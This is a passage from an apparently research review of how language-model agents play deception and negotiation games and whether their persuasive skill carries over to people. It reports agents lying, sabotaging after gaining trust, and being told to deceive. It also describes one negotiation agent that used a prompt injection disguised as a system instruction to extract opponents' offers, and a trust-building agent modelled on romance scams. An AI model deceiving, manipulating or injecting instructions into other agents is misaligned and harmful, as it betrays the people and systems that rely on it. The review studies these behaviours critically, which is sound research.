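A good reputation is also useful to a traitor. Some evil players let early missions succeed, gained the others' trust, and then sabotaged later missions. Ellawela reports this in 36% of games at low reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts) and in 75% at medium and high effort.

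The 75% (9 of 12 games) and the 36% (27 of 76) come from different experiments. In the six low-effort games that Ellawela ran for direct comparison, no evil player used the tactic. Both comparisons suggest that more reasoning makes the tactic more common, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially because agents carried memories between games and may have repeated what had worked before.

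An evil player could wait to sabotage just to avoid immediate suspicion, without any theory about trust. The first mission in a five-player game has only two members, so both become prime suspects if it fails.

### A model of the partner or a habit?

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable. An agent built on one might therefore keep its promises out of habit, without considering how its partner would respond to a betrayal.

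Researchers could separate these explanations as in the Jester experiment, by changing a partner's incentives, but this time keeping the partner's words the same. An agent could receive identical promises from two allies, one who expects many more rounds and would lose by cheating, and one who is about to leave the game. An agent that models its partners should rely on the first promise and guard against the second, while an agreeable one would accept both. Whether the agent keeps its own promises is less revealing, because a player who values honesty for its own sake would keep its word to both allies even if it understood that only one could punish a betrayal.

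No study here runs exactly this test, but several come close. If models kept promises out of general habit, they should keep them even when no later rounds follow. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-round games in which each player had publicly announced an action. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, and when models departed from them, most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of doing so. The models may not have regarded the announcements as their own promises.

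In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in one game but broke it 61.9% of the time in another, which also counts against a fixed habit. In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they would all do better if everyone ordered the cheap one. In groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, the models at first promised to order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although they ordered the same food and earned the same payoffs as before.

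In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the expected length of matches in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. With their payoffs, a player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in each later round if the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating with such a partner therefore earns more points on average when the chance of another round is above 0.5. They set this chance at 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Gemini adapted well to changing conditions, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did very badly among hostile players. Gemini seems to have played strategically and OpenAI's models out of habit, though the models were small and are now old.

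*CoopEval* (2026) found less evidence of calculation in newer tests. Models cooperated more when a game was repeated, but how likely the game was to continue made little difference. They also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history. An agent reasoning about how a partner would reciprocate should usually cooperate more with the players who had just cooperated.

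The best evidence of partner-specific trust comes from *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), in which four agents combined their answers to escape from a room. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, and if nobody submitted a password, a random agent died. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models checked answers 60% to 85% less with memories of earlier games than without them.

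When the partner made one mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that partner, up from 7% without memories. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept spreading their checks evenly across the team, which looks more like general caution. But after the partner made mistakes in two consecutive games, both aimed more than half their checks at that partner, so they could single out a partner when the evidence was stronger. Because the partner was only making mistakes, the experiment measured trust in competence, not honesty.

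*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested trust in a partner's intentions. Five agents negotiated over a series of projects, and one had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, the agents rated their trust in one another. In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating 82.5% to 100% of the time by the fifth game. Yet access to these ratings did not significantly increase the number of deals.

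Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in up to 68.5% of games when it was given explicit advice on how to use the ratings, compared with 45.5% without ratings. The same advice with random ratings produced no significant gain, so the information in the ratings mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its partners more accurately but benefited less. As in Riemer and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment, good predictions did not guarantee good decisions. Some honest agents correctly expected the saboteur to vote no, concluded that the deal was already lost, and voted no themselves. The deal needed only four of the five votes, so their no votes caused it to fail.

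## How do the agents fare against human players?

Language-model agents have matched or beaten people in several studies, but many of those people were new to the game. The results also depend heavily on which model is playing. In one bargaining game, people won nearly twice as often as a mixed pool of models did from the same starting positions, but no more often than the strongest model in the pool.

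### Why games among models can mislead

As Kao and colleagues point out, ratings from a tournament among models don't measure how the models compare with people. A model can climb the ranking by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share, such as Mistral-Small's susceptibility to a fake administrator's command in Diplomacy. Models with similar training may also cooperate more smoothly with each other than with other players.

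People can also change their play when they realize an opponent has found a pattern in it, but many test opponents don't adapt. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, compared people and models playing against programs with fixed strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, probably because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. Models have improved at this, since Llama-2 was bad at exploiting even an opponent that always played the same move.

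The format of a game can also favor one side. Kao and colleagues suspect that taking turns to speak helps the models, and note that people don't normally talk that way. In a group chat, players have to decide when to speak, and a slow reply may arrive after the conversation has moved on.

### GRAIL against students

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL, the Avalon agent that keeps its probabilities outside the language model, with 44 college students in a computer lab. In each game, two students played the evil side, and one student and three copies of an agent played the good side. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with an agent that used OpenAI's o4-mini for all its reasoning. Half the groups played with the o4-mini agent first.

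The researchers didn't tell the students that they were playing with AI. They ran two groups of three at the same time, so that the room held six people, the number of players in one game. They told the agents to type like college students and delayed each message by five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Some students still noticed that some players weren't human.

The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes on proposed teams were also more accurate than those of the students on its side. The evil players rated its comments 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness to the good team, compared with 3.6 for the human teammate's and 3.0 for o4-mini's.

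Rahimirad and colleagues call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. However, GRAIL's human opponents were novices, and no group played with an all-human good side, so we can't tell whether three more students would have done worse than three copies of GRAIL. The comparison with o4-mini also makes GRAIL look better than it should. DeepSeek-R1 had done almost as well as GRAIL in games among agents, but the researchers left it out of the human study because its online service was too slow and unreliable.

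The games among agents predicted these results well. Excluding games against evil teams that moved at random, GRAIL had won 68% of its games against other agents and o4-mini had won 27%. With only 15 games per condition, such a close match is partly luck, but GRAIL also did better than o4-mini against people.

By the end of games among agents, GRAIL's estimates of who was evil were usually nearly certain. Against students, its estimates still separated the two sides by the last rounds, but with much less confidence. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than model agents.

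Another possible reason is that students sabotaged fewer quests than the evil agents did, which would have left GRAIL with less evidence even if the students said nothing deceptive. Novices on the good side may also have voted in confusing ways. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' prompts make a direct comparison difficult. They also found that the chat changed GRAIL's beliefs more in games with people, so tests among agents may understate how much an agent needs to understand conversation.

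### Bargaining over territory

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game that depends more on negotiation than Diplomacy does. It is a simplified version of the board game Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions and can see only nearby territory. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages with one opponent, but any deal they reach is non-binding. A player can also help an opponent by placing troops on their territory, which gives players something concrete to promise.

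Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, with one person against three models in each game. The models came from a pool of six: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 mini. The players didn't know which models they faced. The researchers then replayed the 82 starting positions with models in every seat, first with a model from the pool in the human's place and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro there.

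| | People | Pool of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of games. The pool's 22.0% is close to that because its members were playing each other. People did much better, but half the pool were weaker models. The researchers also used all these games to estimate the strength of each type of player, and found people about as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok.

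People drove harder bargains than the models did. They received more than five promises of troops for every one they gave, while the models gave more than they received. People also ended more negotiations without a deal. The paper gives their deal rate as 73.5% in its introduction and 83.5% elsewhere, but both figures are well below the models' rate. People made more counteroffers than the models, although the difference between people and the model pool could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

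O'Neill and colleagues write in their abstract that people are "significantly less reliable partners" than the models, but their data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between how often people and the pool kept agreements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 read the models' messages and private reasoning to judge whether they had tried to deceive anyone. It found attempted deception in 20.2% of the pool's negotiations and 31.2% of Gemini's. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the pool did despite deceiving more often, since a player can mislead an opponent about its goals and still do what it promised. The study has no comparable figure for people because they did not write down their private reasoning.

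Finally, O'Neill and colleagues changed how one agent negotiated and had it play from 162 starting positions against other models:

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Told to stick with one partner | 16.7% |
| Told to push for better deals | 30.9% |
| Told to seek troops from opponents | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Losing the ability to negotiate nearly halved the agent's win rate (p = 0.013), whereas talk had made little difference among copies of CICERO. This contrast is not surprising, because the designers had simplified the board to make planning easier and negotiation more important. The silent agent's three opponents could also still make deals with each other, so the experiment measures the disadvantage of being the only player who can't talk, which may be greater than the benefit of talk in general.

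Instructing the agent to deceive raised the share of negotiations with inferred deception from 21% to 83%, and the win rate by about ten percentage points (p = 0.017). The lies may not explain the extra wins, because an agent told only to push for better deals won almost as often, with deception in only 30% of its negotiations. Both instructions may have worked by making an accommodating model more selfish. The researchers did not try these instructions against people, who accept fewer deals and may be harder to fool.

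### Dividing a pie with business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The scoring starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. A side's surplus is how much better the deal is than that alternative, and the two surpluses together make up the pie:

share of the pie = own surplus / (own surplus + other side's surplus)

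Suppose a seller has another offer of $500,000 for a building, and the buyer could get an equally good one elsewhere for $600,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the pie is $100,000. At $540,000, the seller gets 40% of the pie and the buyer 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

When negotiators bargain only over price, the total value they can share is fixed, but with several issues they can increase it. For example, a candidate who cares most about location and an employer who cares most about the start date can each give way on what matters less to them. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured the total value negotiators achieved as a fraction of the maximum possible.

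In the price negotiation, held in class, students sold a property to GPT-5. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. But the students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from the scenario favoring the buyer. Having pairs of students play the same scenario, or swapping the roles, would have shown how much.

The second negotiation was about a job offer with seven issues. The students played both roles in roughly equal numbers, and took 53.8% of the pie across 40 deals. Their lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance (p = 0.27). They had also just taken lessons on this type of negotiation, and completed this one as a take-home assignment. The students' better result could therefore come from the coaching, the extra time or the type of problem, and the study can't separate these.

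Some agents also had scaffolding, meaning extra steps around the language model. One step tracked what the other side seemed to want, and another set goals and tactics for the next round. To see how much this helped, the researchers had copies of each model negotiate with each other over a different job offer. The table shows the average size of the pie, where 1 is the largest possible. For comparison, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874.

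| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Scaffolding helped the weaker negotiators most. Several models did significantly worse than pairs of students without scaffolding, but none did with it. GPT-5 had little room to improve, and scaffolding made no clear difference to its share of the surplus in the price negotiation against students (p = 0.21).

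These gains resemble those of Werewolf agents that wrote down their suspicions before speaking. In both cases, prompting a model to think about the other players helped it use abilities it already had. But two copies of a model may find it unusually easy to guess each other's priorities, so a higher combined payoff between copies doesn't show that scaffolding would help a model find good deals with people.

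### Mixed groups in Werewolf and Mafia

In Werewolf and Mafia, researchers usually put one agent in a group of people or one person in a group of agents. Both arrangements make win rates hard to interpret, because one player in a large group has limited influence on the result.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people, in groups of 7 to 12 that each included one agent. Everyone could write at any time. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in two steps. In the first, it decided whether to speak, and was encouraged to say more if it had been quieter than average and less if it had been more talkative. In the second, it wrote the message, which appeared after a delay of one second per word.

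The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as an innocent bystander. It also sent about as many messages per day as they did (4.3 compared with 4.5). This probably helped, because the most talkative player in a round was the most likely to be voted out. But there were only 21 games, with one agent among about eight players, so similar win rates are weak evidence of similar skill.

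Players knew that one of them was an AI, and after each game they guessed which one. They were right 59.6% of the time, while a random guess among the other players would have been right about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues still conclude that people struggled to detect the agent. The agent's messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's.

In an earlier test, described in *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), eight students played Werewolf with language models, and they too all found the models easy to spot. The models kept urging others to share information instead of analyzing the game. They also showed confusion, in one case accusing a player of staying silent when that player's turn had not yet come.

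Two studies from 2026 instead placed one person among agents. In *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 16 volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with four agents. The volunteers spoke to a camera, and the agents answered through animated faces. Most of the volunteers had played Werewolf before, but two had never heard the rules.

The researchers had trained their own agent, CaM-Wolf, to base its guesses on the evidence it cited. During training, they deleted a cited observation from the game record and asked for a new guess. If the guess stayed the same, the observation had apparently not mattered, and the agent lost part of its reward.

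CaM-Wolf was on the winning side in 46.8% of its games with people, compared with 45.2% for the volunteers and 20.0% for a basic prompted agent. The gap between CaM-Wolf and the volunteers is too small to be meaningful. CaM-Wolf also attracted little suspicion. The human player voted against it 0.05 times per game on average, compared with 0.88 for the basic agent.

CaM-Wolf's success with people may come mainly from sounding reasonable, and does not seem to come from knowing the other players' roles. In separate seven-player games against other agents, it identified 32.6% of the other players' roles correctly after two days of discussion. That was the best score of the five agents tested, but calling everyone an ordinary villager would have been right about 43% of the time.

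He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, had one person play Werewolf with seven models. The person's side won 7 of 10 games when the person played a villager or another good role, and 8 of 10 when the person played a werewolf. In comparable games with only models, the good side won 18 of 20 and the werewolves won 9 of 20. The person may have made the werewolves stronger and the good side weaker, but chance could explain both differences. The selection of the 12 participants also included a questionnaire that screened out the least assertive people.

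The models in that study did not talk much like people. In one published transcript, all seven models opened their speeches with one of two stock sentences, either declining to reveal a role or promising to look at the speeches and votes first. The lone human must have been easy to pick out, so a person's results in such a group may reflect how models react to an unusual speaker more than how well the person reads or deceives them.

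### Children against their own impostors

In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a game at a summer camp in which middle schoolers tried to spot AI models imitating them. Three students chatted under code names with three AI impostors, each posing as one of the students. GPT-4o mini drafted each impostor's replies from the student's personal details, then rewrote them in that student's style. After 100 seconds of chat, the students voted on whom to remove.

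On the first day, the students cast 79.3% of their votes for an impostor. On the second day, this rose to 86.7%, although the impostors now had more information about the students and wrote more like them. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Detection was also better on the second day in a separate analysis that accounted for the stage of the game and for differences between students.

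The baseline for this task is high, because three of the five other players in the first round are impostors and a random vote is right 60% of the time. Students could also easily recognize the impostor claiming to be them, which gave each student one safe vote. Two researchers who later read the full transcripts without a time limit were right about 92% of the time on both days.

The students' tactics improved between the first and second day. The share of their messages that were random or irrelevant fell from 38% to 9%, while the share that made use of something the AI couldn't know or do rose from 3% to 15%. For example, one student asked what color the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat and found that an impostor would answer six, although only three were human. Students also coordinated their votes more, and one told the others not to answer questions.

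These students were reasoning about what another player could know, since an impostor can copy a child's slang but can't see the room. Testing for that knowledge would not expose a werewolf, who sits in the same room as everybody else, so the study is better evidence about recognizing a machine than about finding a hidden enemy.

### Which conclusions hold up?

The main studies differ in several ways that could affect their results:

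| Game | People | Did they know about the AI? | Time pressure | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon with GRAIL | College students, mostly novices | No | Live chat | GRAIL and o4-mini |
| *Cooperate to Compete* | Students and faculty | Yes, but not which models | Turns, with play paused for talks | Six, from weak to strong |
| *PieArena* | Trained business students | Probably | One exercise in class, one at home | GPT-5 |
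| Mafia in *Time to Talk* | Fluent English speakers | Yes, but not which player | Live chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Impostor game | Middle schoolers | Yes | 100 seconds per round | GPT-4o mini |

The strength of the agent clearly matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro won twice as often as the pool it belonged to, and the best and worst agents in the *CaM-Wolf* study were 27 percentage points apart. So a general claim that people are better or worse than AI at these games means little unless we know which model they played. Several of the models are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

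None of the studies supports the conclusion that agents can beat experts. The business students had the most relevant training, but they were not professional negotiators. No study here tested a language-model agent against a group of strong Avalon or Werewolf players. CICERO's league opponents were probably more experienced at their game than most of these participants, but CICERO relied on a planner built for Diplomacy.

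The effect of telling people about the AI is unknown, because no study varied this while keeping the agent the same, but it could be large. When people knew that bots were present, they lied to CICERO more than to each other, and the schoolchildren invented questions that only make sense if some players are machines. GRAIL might have won fewer games if the students had known that an AI was playing.

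The finding that models are accommodating negotiators is better supported. The differences in how often players closed deals and promised troops were large, and they held for Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as for the pool. The finding also fits with the large Llama model giving in to evil players in Avalon. But the evidence comes mainly from one game, and the right design or instructions can make a model less accommodating. For example, CICERO's planner discounted promises, and CICERO was harder to persuade than people were.

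Whether people or models are better at deception remains open. Rahimirad and colleagues concluded that people are better, while Kao and colleagues concluded from their Mafia games that models are. In both studies, the people and the models also differed in ways other than their skill at deception.

A fairer test would replace one member of a human group with an agent and compare the results with the same group's all-human games. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* used this design with 20 teams of seven people. Each team played ten games among themselves, ten with one agent in place of a member, and ten with a different agent in place of a member. Repeating this test with experienced players and current models, and telling only some teams about the agent, would separate several explanations that these studies do not distinguish.

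## How far do results from games apply to people outside them?

Nearly all the people in the experiments so far knew they were playing a game. They knew what winning meant, what they could do next, and that others might lie to them. People outside games often know none of this, which both helps and hinders a manipulator.

### What the rules supply

Players know from the rules what everyone wants. In Diplomacy all seven players want supply centers. In Werewolf each player wants either to expose the werewolves or to protect them, and no argument will make a villager want the werewolves to win. Outside a game, a persuader has to find out what someone cares about, which makes it harder to tailor arguments. But the other person may not know what the persuader wants either, and people's wishes can change, as when a salesperson makes a customer want a bigger car.

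Games also give players a short list of moves. An Avalon player votes to approve or reject a team, and CICERO could estimate the value of each plausible set of orders. This kind of planning would be hard to apply to a friendship or a family quarrel, where nobody can list the options. An agent that relies on conversation alone may benefit from having no fixed list, because it can change its request or try again later.

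Everyone who plays Werewolf accepts that some players will lie. People outside games are probably less guarded, so a lie should work better on them. The liar can also lose a job or be convicted of a crime, though these penalties deter someone using an anonymous account in another country much less than they deter a colleague.

Feedback is often quicker in games than outside them. Werewolf players usually learn someone's role as soon as they exile that person, and an agent that plays thousands of games can learn which messages help it win. Someone who takes bad advice about a pension might not find out for twenty years. Slow feedback makes it harder to train an agent to manipulate people by trial and error, but also harder for victims to notice and warn others. Some results outside games also arrive quickly, such as whether a person replies or pays.

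A Diplomacy player faces the same six opponents throughout, however stubborn they are, while a scammer can look for easier targets. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds an emotional bond with someone online and then steers them into a fraudulent investment. The scammers contacted people in large numbers and dropped those who kept expressing doubts. Even a weak persuader can succeed this way. If a message has an independent 1% chance of working on each person, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of working on at least one of 500 people. But a target outside a game can ask for help from someone the manipulator never chose to deal with, such as a relative or a bank clerk.

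Finally, players can't easily leave a game. A villager who distrusts everyone still has to vote, but a person who feels uneasy about a stranger online can stop replying. Being able to leave probably makes people harder to influence in most cases, especially when the manipulator needs weeks to succeed. It protects them less if they are lonely or depend on the manipulator for work or housing.

How these effects balance is a question for experiments, and a few have kept some of a game's rules while dropping others.

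### Finding out what a target knows and wants

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests planning theory of mind, which means planning how to change what someone does based on an understanding of their beliefs and desires. Most tests of theory of mind require only a prediction. In the paper's task, called MindGames, the persuader does not know the other side's goals at the start. The task is separate from *MINDGAMES*, the competition at NeurIPS 2025.

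A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target starts out preferring one of the other two proposals, and would prefer the remaining one if it knew all nine facts. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the missing facts and withhold the other two.

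Suppose that the persuader wants A, that the target likes all three things equally, and that each rise or fall is worth one point. (These scores are invented.)

| What the target has learned | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

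In the second row A and C are tied, and the target keeps its earlier choice.

The target was a program that treated every fact it received as true and always chose the best proposal given its information. It answered questions about its information and preferences, but never volunteered anything. Persuaders could send up to eight messages and could not give it false facts. They could see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask about these in the "hidden" condition.

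A persuader who ignored the target and revealed *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance of never revealing either of the two harmful facts. The second is the chance that both useful facts come up among the other seven. The product peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6, and the researchers rounded this up to 10% for their tests.

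The 124 participants won 29% of about 200 hidden games and 22% of about 200 revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but its score in hidden games is uncertain because the published figures conflict. That score is reported as 11 percentage points below the human score, which implies 18%, and as 68 points below the model's own revealed score, which implies 10%. Moore and colleagues found that the model's hidden-game score was not significantly above the 10% they allowed for chance.

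The model's main mistake was to reveal facts before asking questions. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. When the researchers turned each message into an explicit choice between asking and revealing, o1-preview won 80% of 20 hidden games. It won 60% of another 20 after reading an example of a successful game. A hint that questions might be useful did not help.

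Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce actions, and that language models have only learned associations. The 80% score suggests a narrower explanation, at least for o1-preview, which could ask questions and use the answers but seldom did so on its own. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting an opponent's move and acting on the prediction. The human scores also complicate the conclusion. Some people never won a game, and people did no better when they could see the target's wishes, perhaps because they found it hard to work out which facts would change the target's choice.

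*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reran the task for 200 games with a newer model, OpenAI's o3, and compared the results with the earlier human ones. o3 won 65% of the revealed games but only 6% of the hidden ones. The model did ask questions this time, 4.7 per hidden game compared with 6.1 for people, but it also revealed 5.3 facts per game, more than twice as many as people did.

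Models newer than o3 may do better. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models a related task without dialogue, in which they had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make someone believe that a coffee machine is still in the kitchen, the model has to get that person out of the room before moving the machine. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks. It was the only model to do better than the 40 people in the study, though its results varied more than theirs when the setting changed, such as from a hospital to a wedding.

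GPT-5 can therefore plan several steps ahead to change what a character believes. But these characters only watched what happened around them and had no preferences to discover, so the task did not test the skill that o3 lacked. All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a good sign for alignment, but it could just reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since creating a false belief also requires hiding something.

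### Replacing the program with people

Charm, boredom and flattery could not affect the program. Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments with people as the targets instead. In one, the targets role-played and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted values the researchers had assigned them. In the other, targets followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

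| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In the hidden condition, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance with both kinds of human target (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58). Its lead in the revealed condition was larger and statistically significant. o3's score in the hidden condition rose from 6% with the program to about 50% with people.

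o3 asked role-playing targets an average of 0.4 questions per hidden game, so it did not achieve this by finding out more. The researchers also checked how the program would have responded to the same conversations. o3 would have persuaded it only 2% of the time, the same rate as human persuaders.

Part of the explanation is that people are more cooperative than the program. The role-players mentioned what they wanted without being asked, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could pick the one the persuader preferred, while the program stuck with its first choice. The role-players almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen from the same information, and 19% of the time they chose a better one. Much of this persuasion therefore left the targets no worse off.

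Rhetoric may explain some of the rest. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. In a game against the program, it described one effect as a "10-point swing", although the game specified only whether each effect was a rise, a fall or no change. The made-up number had no effect on the program, but it might have swayed a person.

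The chance baseline for human targets is also unclear, because the 7.5% figure applies to the program. A person confused by the conversation who picked one of three proposals at random would choose the persuader's favorite a third of the time, close to the 34% and 37% that human persuaders scored in the hidden condition. With role-players, o3 succeeded in 22 of 43 hidden games, compared with about 14 expected from random picks. With people following their own values, it succeeded in 10 of 23, compared with about 8. A third may be too high a baseline, because a target who ignored the persuader would have kept the original choice. A control group that chatted about something unrelated would help establish the right baseline.

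The researchers also excluded 406 of the 835 games in these two experiments because the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games.

These targets were easier to influence than many people would be in everyday life. They were instructed to listen to the other player to help make their choice, and they had agreed to stay for the whole game. Neither reason to pay attention applies to someone who gets unrequested advice from a stranger. The experiments therefore include real people and real values, but they don't reproduce the suspicion people can feel toward a stranger or how easily they can leave.

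### Tactics that work on models

Success against other models can be an even poorer guide to success with people. In February 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition in which 278 entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 180,098 negotiations between these agents over matters such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

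One of the agents that got the most for itself used prompt injection. It sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, which led them to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably see such a request as inappropriate. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited".

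Friendliness looks more likely to work on people. GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions for warmth and for dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests). Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one more often.

Unlike Werewolf players, these agents could leave, which helps explain why warmth worked. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics, without regard for fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to get much for itself. But Curhan added in Walsh's article that a negotiator with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful, and this applies to people too.

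Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that their findings also apply to negotiations with people. Their evidence is that AI ratings of how satisfying a negotiation was correlated with human ratings at 0.576, which means that one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The ratings also measure only satisfaction, and a tactic can succeed while leaving the other side dissatisfied. For example, the prompt-injection agent was very good at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction.

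No humans negotiated in the competition, so it can't directly show which tactics fail on people. Studies such as *PieArena*, in which GPT-5 bargained with business students, are better evidence of how well models negotiate with people. The agents in the competition also had no prospect of future dealings, so a bad reputation could not hurt a ruthless agent later.

### Does training on games carry over?

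Training on games could also make a model more persuasive outside them. There is little evidence for this, and most of it comes from other games. The small model that He, Li and colleagues trained on three social games improved much less in unfamiliar games than in those three. Saad and colleagues' training on artificial Avalon dialogue carried over only partly to games between people.

The "Generalization Track" of the NeurIPS competition combined scores from Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and entrants could refine their agents on all three before the final stage. Despite the track's name, *MINDGAMES* therefore measured how broadly an agent could play rather than how it coped with something new.

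Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning made models better at both inferring hidden roles and steering votes, but it rewarded them for influencing other language models, which could teach habits that don't work on people. In four repeated training runs, Qwen2.5-7B got better at steering votes in One Night Werewolf by 7 to 26 percentage points, and its messages grew longer in every run. Length can't fully explain the improvement, because some other models improved without writing much more. But a long message that persuades other models might only draw suspicion in a group of people who type four or five words at a time.

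Zhang and colleagues also report that human judges rated the trained models' behavior as more strategic, persuasive and socially useful. These ratings are weak evidence that the models influence people, because a judge can find a message persuasive and still not change any decision.

These results don't show whether a model trained on Werewolf gets better at tasks like selling insurance or settling a dispute between neighbors. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on social games and another for just as long on something unrelated, then compare how well they persuade people who aren't playing a game.

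### A week of conversation

The most direct evidence about people outside games comes from the study of romance-baiting scams. Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week as part of research into how people form relationships online. One was a person, and the other was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both tried to build trust, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told the volunteers the truth afterward.

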